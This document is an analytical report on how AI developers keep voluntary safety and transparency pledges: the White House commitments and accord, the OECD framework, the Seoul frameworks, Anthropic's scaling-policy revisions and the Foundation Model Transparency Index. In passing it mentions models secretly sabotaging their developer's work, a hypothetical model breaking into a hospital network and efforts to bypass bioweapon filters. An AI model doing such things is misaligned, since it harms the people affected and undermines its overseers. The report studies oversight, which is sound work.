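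Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The agreement rate isn't especially high for yes-or-no questions, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so small gaps between companies mean little. OpenAI, for example, leads Anthropic by a single indicator.

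The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, which was their second-best result. But they were much more willing to report some things than others:

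| What the company had to report | Companies that did so, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Suitable uses | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

A company has commercial reasons to describe what its model does well, and a list of forbidden uses may protect it if a customer misuses the model. Test results are riskier to publish, and only Anthropic and OpenAI earned both of the last two points. Amazon missed one of the two because it described its adversarial testing without giving the results. The average of 64% therefore overstates how well the companies did on the information that matters most for safety.

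The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, is misleading because half the companies made no models that generate images or sound and got the points automatically. Anthropic received four points this way, as many as Apple earned in the whole study.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because it is inconsistent about whether Palantir scored zero or full marks. Either way, at least ten companies got no points. The next lowest averages were for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%), then for adversarial testing and work on society's greatest challenges (both about 35%).

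Information sharing averaged 53%, but results varied widely across its four indicators. All 16 companies belonged to a suitable forum, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which was then the government's testing body. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies beyond what they published. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared any with the government, through agreements that gave the Institute access to their models.

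### Promises kept in private

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it, and that only the sixth commitment required publication. If Google had sent officials a confidential briefing on a model's hacking skills every month, it would still have scored zero on sharing information with the government.

Relying on public documents is not a flaw when assessing public reporting, because a report that nobody outside the company can read doesn't keep a promise to publish. The researchers looked through hundreds of documents, and the one real risk is that they missed something, since companies sometimes make important pages hard to find or take them down.

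For the other commitments, the scores are a poor guide to what companies did. A low security score could mean that a company protects its models badly, or that it protects them well but withholds the details to avoid helping thieves, and the study can't distinguish between the two. It would be unfair to conclude from the study that 14 companies told the government nothing.

But the study is still useful as a measure of how much each company has told the public. The White House presented the commitments as a way to earn public trust, and people can't reasonably base their trust on briefings they have never heard of. Companies could also have published more without revealing secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, disclosed that they had agreements with the Institute without disclosing what its staff found. At least one company met each of the three security indicators, so that information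 can't all have been too dangerous to publish.

Some evidence suggests that private compliance doesn't explain all the gaps. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep each promise, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she too found less progress on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting, even though the companies could have told her about unpublished work. Their replies were brief, though, and a company might be as reluctant to describe its security to a journalist as on its website.

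The scoring rules also produce errors in the companies' favour. A company that published a description of its security practices got the point whether or not the practices worked. Companies also got credit when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. An inspector with access to the companies would probably have raised some scores and lowered others.

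The researchers propose that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they have done about each promise. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its commitments. Such reports would remove the excuse that nobody asked for evidence, but readers would still have only the company's word. The researchers disagreed with several companies' claims to have kept their promises. Salesforce, for example, took credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

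### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. One of the code's 11 actions is public reporting. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes a September 2023 statement in which G7 ministers, in nearly the same words as the White House, suggested that developers "publicly report models' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

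Companies signed the White House commitments but not the G7 code, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). So at first researchers had no list of companies whose conduct they could compare with the code.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. In the first version, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a company answered 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how it identifies risks, how it secures its systems and who in the company is responsible. Answers could be any length and could cover one model or the whole organisation.

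The OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name. It doesn't review, verify or redact them first, and companies must not include confidential information. Unlike the EU Code, the framework therefore has no fuller version for officials. A developer willing to tell a regulator but not the public about a weak safeguard has to leave it out. Taking part doesn't certify that a company follows the G7 code, and no authority can demand the records behind an answer.

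### Who took part, and who came back

The OECD's list has 25 reports from 2025, including ones from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the end of November 2026, it had 35 more. Sixteen of the first 25 participants reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. The other 19 reports came from newcomers, such as RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. Cohere is probably the only newcomer widely known for building large models.

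Meta, Apple, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral AI don't appear in either year. Alibaba and DeepSeek are also absent, though the first round's rules on where participants could be based seem to have excluded Chinese companies. Meta's absence is consistent with its refusal to sign the EU Code, but Mistral signed that code, which is much more demanding.

Some organisations that pledged to report have not done so. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework in May 2026 and named more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that didn't. The promise had no firm deadline, and Amazon's previous report was only 13 months old, so its new one may just be late. But if a company never reports, the OECD can only leave its name off the list.

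### The quality of the answers

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports that companies had submitted by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers too general to verify. Companies often described a process without making clear whether it was in use or only planned. They said they tested their models for safety but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, showing how well the safeguards worked.

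The companies' answers lacked detail partly because of how the questions were worded. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully with a yes and a general statement of its values. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they remove personal details from training data.

The reports alone were also a poor basis for comparing developers. Thirteen participants described the whole company, one focused on a model, and ten mixed the two. In the table of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled, the reports range from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic submitted 10 pages, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14. Length is a crude measure, though, and Anthropic publishes a great deal elsewhere.

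Some large developers gave less detail than smaller firms, despite having more staff, and linked to their own documents instead. Linking saves work, and a system card may well be better than anything that would fit in a questionnaire. But the company can change or delete the linked page. A reader in 2028 may then be unable to find out what the company claimed in 2025, which defeats much of the purpose of a yearly report.

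The review is fairly friendly, crediting the framework with helping companies find gaps in their risk management and proposing to improve it rather than abolish it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the review, and one author has since taken a job at Amazon's cloud business. If anything, these ties make the criticisms more convincing, because the donors' own reports are among those it reviews.

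The second version deals with some of the problems by simplifying the structure, separating the questions for model developers from those for companies that only use models, and covering AI agents. But the OECD still doesn't check the answers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the framework voluntary, self-attested and unverified. They want companies to state which risks they face and which safeguards address each one.

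Their own data suggest why that would help. They read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and noted which AI risks each one acknowledged. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, which is roughly the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample excludes unlisted developers, so these figures don't describe the whole industry. Still, companies that choose which risks to discuss seem to choose familiar ones, and asking about each risk in turn would make omissions visible.

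A stricter questionnaire might get fewer responses. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework had submitted a report by late 2025, even though the framework let them write whatever they liked.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and the companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

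Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use, for example for skills relevant to cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

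The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit findings or send them to the government. In the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, the auditors report only to the board committee. The accord mentions building trust with customers and the public, but it relies on the existence of the controls to do so.

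Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring missed a model's attempt to break into a hospital's network. The auditor tells the committee, which has to make sure the company fixes the problem. The hospital, the government and the company's competitors might never hear of it, and the company would still have kept its promise. The law could still require the company to tell someone.

The accord goes further on auditing than the 2023 commitments, which called for outsiders to test models but not to check a company's controls as a whole. But each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards.

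The accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 pledge. Companies promised in 2023 to publish reports, which anyone could look for, and Wang and colleagues did. A researcher scoring the accord the same way could check whether a company had announced an auditor and a committee, but would have no promised report to read. The 2023 pledge still applies, at least on paper, because it was to last until regulations replaced it, and the accord is voluntary. It covers five of the accord's six signatories, all except xAI.

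The American government may also get information through a separate voluntary scheme. Trump ordered it in June 2026, and it lets officials examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord does not oblige companies to give those officials their audit reports. Its text allows that it may one day make sense to turn the four layers into law, and a law could add an outside recipient for the reports.

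The EU's AI Office might see some of these reports before the US government does. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the EU Code's safety chapter, so their Model Reports must include any available reports from outside reviewers. A company could argue that a general audit of its controls isn't a report on a particular model, but that would be hard to defend if the audit covered the safeguards that model's safety depends on.

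## The Seoul commitments and the record of published safety reports

Unlike the White House accord, an earlier pledge gives the public something to read. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to be open about how they applied them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) initially had 16 signatories, and more had joined by February 2025. The signatories come from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, whose developers have mostly stayed out of the American and European arrangements.

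### What the signatories promised to disclose

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, contains five promises about disclosure:

- Each company publishes a safety framework focused on severe risks.
- It is publicly transparent about how it carries out its other commitments, such as assessing risks, setting thresholds for intolerable risk and assigning responsibility inside the company.
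- It shares more detailed information that it can't publish with "trusted actors", including its home government, as appropriate.
- It explains how outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part, if at all, in assessing its models' risks and its adherence to the framework.
- If its approach changes, it publishes an update with its reasons.

Only the framework had a deadline. The text doesn't require a system card for each model, or any other document on release day. A company could therefore release a model in March, explain in June how it had tested the model, and argue that it had been transparent.

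The second promise exempts information whose release would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This is narrower than a plain right to redact. With a plain right to redact commercially sensitive information, a developer whose filters fail to stop one in five dangerous chemistry requests could withhold that figure because customers might leave. Under the Seoul wording, it would also have to weigh the lost sales against the figure's value to customers, researchers and the emergency services. It would probably have to publish the failure rate but could withhold the phrasing that gets past the filters. The December 2024 draft of the EU Code included a similar balancing test, which the final Code dropped.

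The wording is less clear about whether the balancing test covers safety risks as well as commercial information. If it covers only commercial information, a developer may withhold anything that increases risk at all, and almost any detail about a dangerous capability might increase it a little. Applying the test to both makes more sense. In practice, the developer applies the test, and nobody is responsible for checking the result.

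The promise to share more with governments is also limited. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so France has no particular claim to information from OpenAI, although people in France use its models. The company can also decide what to share, because the promise applies only "as appropriate". By contrast, a signatory of the EU Code must give the AI Office its framework and Model Report wherever the signatory is based.

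The companies also agreed to assess risks before and during training, again "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines how this commitment fits with the promise of transparency. The public may not know that an unreleased model exists, so anything the company tells its government at this stage may be the only warning that anyone outside the company receives.

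### How many companies published a framework

In 2024, only three developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had detailed public commitments of the kind called for at the Seoul summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

The number rose to twelve around the Paris summit, though xAI had only a draft by then. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, still counted twelve in a version of their paper revised after February 2026:

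| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Counted in neither group | IBM, Samsung Electronics |

Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) had published a framework, which was the easiest promise to check. The deadline seems to have prompted most of them, since nine published their first framework after METR's count. The other eight signatories were no closer to compliance a year after the deadline.

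Mistral later signed the EU Code, including the safety chapter. If one of its models carries systemic risk, Mistral must give the AI Office a full framework, but it could still publish none.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept.

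A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring, each for different headings, and two others reviewed every score. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 decisions, so a company that disagrees with one can point to the passage it thinks they misread.

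Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, ahead of Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Amazon and Microsoft (18% each), NVIDIA and xAI (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding. A framework that combined the best commitment from any company on every criterion would score 54%. But that is three times the median of 18%, so most companies could score much higher by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

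The results on disclosure are uneven:

| What the framework should promise | Strongest scores | Weaker scores |
|---|---|---|
| To share evaluation results with the public, governments and staff | Anthropic 77%; Microsoft and OpenAI 64% | Google DeepMind 43%; the lowest score is 0% |
| To publish information about the risks it covers | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI 75% | Google DeepMind 25% |
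| To describe who makes decisions | Microsoft 90% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic and xAI 10% |
| To share information with governments and other companies | Anthropic and G42 90% | Seven companies 25% or less |
| To let outside evaluators report freely | None | All twelve 0% |

Companies that promise a lot to the public don't necessarily promise much to governments. OpenAI scored 75% for publishing information about risks but only 10% for sharing it with governments and peers, because its framework mentions working with them without specifying what they would receive. G42 scored 50% for publication and 90% for sharing. The Seoul text has separate promises for publication and for sharing with governments and peers, and few companies made firm commitments on both.

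The last row is the most worrying because no framework commits the company to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A developer could invite a laboratory to test its model and block publication of results it dislikes without breaking its own framework. Signatories of the EU Code have at least promised not to retaliate against outside evaluators they give access to after release.

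The study assessed only frameworks, not system cards or internal practice. A company can therefore score well on a promise it doesn't keep, and the researchers give xAI as an example. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, and the company scored 75% for promising to publish information about risks, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

### Late and missing system cards

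Grok 4 was one of three disputed releases in 2025:

| Model | Release | System card or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google said it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The first card was short, and more detailed results followed more than a month after the model's release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

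The parliamentarians had the better argument about the "experimental" label, because the Seoul text has no exception for experimental models and members of the public who used the model in March faced the same risks regardless of the label. The text also sets no deadline for reporting on a model, so Google had the better argument about the date. The dispute was hard to settle because the signatories had promised openness without specifying which documents they would publish or when.

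OpenAI instead said that GPT-4.1 didn't need its own system card because it wasn't a frontier model. The Seoul text offers some support for this, since it covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and OpenAI already had stronger models on the market. But the developer decides whether its model meets that definition, and readers need test results to check that decision. A month after the release, OpenAI opened a web page of safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1. The page helped readers compare models but was much less detailed than a system card.

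xAI's case is the clearest, since Grok 4 was its flagship model and nobody could call it a minor release. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing card in public. They work for competitors, but their complaint was easy to verify.

All three disputes arose because outsiders knew which reports to look for. They could check a release date against a company's website without the company's help. If the developers had promised these reports only to a government, the public would probably not have noticed a delay of 22 or 42 days.

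Anthropic's record was more orderly in 2026, but its system cards became only one part of what it publishes about a model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it promised a report on sabotage risks, such as a model secretly undermining its developer's work, for each later model clearly more capable than that one. It released the public version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), when the model already had a system card. The company explained that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were becoming more subjective than it would like.

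Two weeks later Anthropic moved much of its overall risk analysis from system cards to periodic reports, so the length of a card is now a poor measure of how much the company discloses. A reader who wants the full picture of Claude Mythos 5, for instance, also needs the Risk Report of August 2026. Periodic reports allow more room for analysis, but someone deciding whether to use a new model needs the information at release, and the fuller report may come months later.

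### When developers rewrite their promises

A voluntary framework binds a company only until the company changes it. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that both companies had weakened some of their commitments without clear justification.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside testers would examine its safeguards and that it would immediately notify law enforcement in certain cases. In the August version, xAI dropped the promise of outside testing, said only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. The company may have had a good technical reason to remove the thresholds, but without an explanation, a reader could reasonably suspect that it did so because Grok 4 had exceeded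 some of them.

Google DeepMind made its definitions less precise. Its earlier framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new framework refers to "historical rates", which makes it harder to prove that a model has reached the threshold. The new framework also lets the company justify a release partly by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. The AI Office accepts such arguments from signatories to the EU code only in exceptional circumstances, so Google may confidentially have to meet a stricter standard than the one it has published.

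Under the Seoul text, companies should explain such changes. The text also describes all eight commitments as approaches that "may evolve in the future", so a signatory could argue that it may revise any of them, including the commitment to transparency, if it publishes its reasons. On that reading, a company would more clearly breach the text by failing to explain a change than by making one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

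Anthropic made the largest change and explained it at length. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of its safety framework, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The rewritten version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that general commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

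Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until it matches their overall standard.

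Neither promise covers the situation that probably worries people most, in which several companies are racing and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. This argument about the total risk from AI is serious, but it makes the company's conduct depend on how it assesses its rivals. A later revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, as it already was before the revision.

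The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets its approach evolve and that it gave reasons for the change, as the text requires. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic, but not xAI or Google DeepMind, with extensive public reasoning.

Others disagree about how much that excuses. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points can be right, because Anthropic can be candid about the old pledge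 and still harm the people who relied on it.

### What Anthropic now promises to publish

In exchange, readers get more information. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models, and on internal models that could pose significant additional risks. The report must include:

- the ways in which models could cause a catastrophe, and the evidence on whether they are capable of it
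- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify it
- noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report

If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must also publish an analysis of how the new model changes the risks. It must compare each new model with the last one it analysed, so it can't avoid the analysis indefinitely by releasing a series of slightly better models. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models doesn't clearly prevent small changes from accumulating without analysis.

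Anthropic also publishes a redacted Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding safety goals on which it grades itself, and keeps old versions available. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of one goal, which was to find ways around Anthropic's own biological- and chemical-weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders in its reward programme do. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can use the archive to check that Anthropic didn't lower the target, but Anthropic judged whether it had met the target using its own comparison.

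The August 2026 Risk Report shows what periodic reporting can add. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used the report to disclose that these filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and downgraded its own verdict from February. A system card might easily have omitted this, since it concerned the company's operations and not a new model's abilities. The promise to report departures from earlier safeguards gave Anthropic a reason to disclose it. Readers of the February report couldn't have discovered the gap themselves, which also shows the limits of self-reporting.

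### Redactions, and who sees the full text

Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum, but its policy permits them for broad reasons. These include legal obligations, public safety, privacy and intellectual property (which covers any "confidential business information"), and the list isn't exhaustive. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to weigh commercial harm against the benefit to society, as the Seoul commitments do. On paper, it therefore lets Anthropic redact more than the commitments the company signed in 2024 do.

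Its rules on marking redactions are better. Since July 2026 the company must disclose each redaction in the public version and aim to give a brief reason, which the EU Code doesn't require of anyone. "Trade secret" would be a weak reason, but readers could at least see that something was missing from the section on biological weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust requests one, though that review may be private and cover only part of the report. It must also arrange one if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted so heavily that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic works towards outside review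 but isn't required to obtain it.

When the duty applies, the rules are fairly strong. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. For a public review, Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days on the report's reasoning and the redactions. They may criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information. This resembles the proposal to let vetted researchers read the full Model Reports under the EU Code, except that the developer chooses the readers.

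Anthropic revised these arrangements four times in less than five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in version 3.4, includes a log of the changes, of which these affect disclosure:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, which determines whether a model is "highly capable" |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
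| 3.3 | 26 May | Adjusts when a single model needs its own risk analysis |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Anthropic must disclose redactions; at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance; different reviewers may read different parts; the threshold changes again |

Some of these changes, particularly the Trust's new powers, strengthen outside scrutiny, while others restrict it. Most employees now get a version with minimal redactions, which Anthropic justifies by the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material, so fewer people can notice if the public version hides something important. Splitting the review also means that no outsider has to see the whole argument, so a contradiction between two sections could go unnoticed.

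The revisions to the threshold may matter more than they appear to, because the threshold also determines when outside review can become compulsory without a request from the Trust. Under version 3.4, a model doesn't cross it if AI tools make progress dramatically faster but other factors slow the overall pace down again. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. That is plausible, but it means the company can narrow its duty to show outsiders the full text by refining a technical term, even if it has no intention of avoiding scrutiny.

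Anthropic had earlier loosened a requirement after missing it. In October 2024 it admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which may well be true. The public knows about the missed deadline only because the company disclosed it.

Outsiders have begun to test the new reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Such a review can help readers more than an endorsement or a rejection, because a weak method may fail on the next model even if it reached the right conclusion this time. Anthropic doesn't have to act on the criticism, and it can change the policy again if it dislikes the process, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it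 takes effect.

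## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: disclosure scored year by year

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much each developer tells the public, whereas the studies of the White House and Seoul pledges checked whether developers had kept particular promises. "Foundation model" is roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started the index in October 2023, and researchers from Berkeley joined them for the third edition in December 2025. No fourth edition seems to have appeared by 13 October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as in its third edition.

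### How a developer earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* has 34 "upstream" indicators, which cover what goes into a company's flagship model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company monitors them.

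Each indicator has notes on what qualifies. One point requires the developer to test its model's risks before release and publish the results when the model comes out. The invented developer of Alder wouldn't get this point because it published its safety summary six weeks after release. Another point requires the developer to disclose the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the risk tests.

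For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to write a report addressing all 100 indicators. Seven did so, and the researchers compiled reports on six others (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from the companies' public documents. The remaining ten got no score. One of them said this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses.

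Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. They then sent each company its provisional scores. The companies had a week to reply, and many argued their case in emails and meetings. On average, they corrected or added to their disclosures for 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points during this phase, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

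### Three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | Up to 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 14–95 |

The first two editions used the same indicators, so the rise in 2024 is fairly easy to explain. In 2023 the researchers scored only what they could find. In 2024 they contacted 19 companies, and 14 sent reports (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024)). The researchers published these reports, so companies could get credit for including previously unpublished information. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators this way.

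The results for 2025 varied more. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in any edition, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than 10 points. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

### Why the average fell

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but most of the fall comes from changes in which companies took part. The published scores allow a rough breakdown:

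1. Five companies from 2024, including Microsoft and Stability AI, dropped out. They had scored well, and the nine that remained had a 2024 average of about 55, compared with 58 for all 14.
2. Those nine companies then fell to an average of 49.
3. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged only 21.5, which brought the overall figure down to 41.

Companies joining and leaving the index account for about 11 of the 17 points, and lower scores at the companies that stayed account for only about 6. Among those that stayed, IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them, while the other seven lost about 15 each on average.

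It's harder to tell how much of the decline at those seven companies reflects greater secrecy. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, only nine stayed the same, 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging older ones, and 55 were new. Many are stricter. Previously a company could get a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the specific abilities it trained the model for. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could have lost points. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped writing their own reports, which probably lowered their scores. The paper doesn't calculate how much each change contributed to the decline.

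Still, some developers disclosed less than they had before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and gave figures for computation, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025.

The rankings also suggest a real change. Among the six companies in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Stricter indicators would lower every company's score, so they can't by themselves explain this reversal, though a different choice of topics might have favoured some companies over others.

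Some of the losses the researchers list are less worrying. Mistral's earlier model had open weights (parameters that anyone can download) and its 2025 flagship didn't, so the company changed what it offers as well as what it discloses. Meta once disclosed the number of chips it used for training, and in 2025 it gave their type and total running time instead. The paper counts this as a partial loss of transparency, but the running time makes it easier to estimate the computation used.

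### What developers disclose least

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. The next lowest scores were for data on how much people use the models and for what (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' impact (29%). Companies scored much higher on safeguards for the companies and people who use their models (75%) and on their acceptable-use rules (69%), which help customers and can protect the developer in a dispute.

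The pattern for safety resembles the one in the White House study. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of risk tests at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI showed how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model scored well because its training data included the answers.

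The researchers suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data and that competition discourages them from discussing computing power. Google argued more specifically that figures for computation and parameters, combined with a model's architecture and a summary of its data, could reveal Google's methods to competitors and help attackers.

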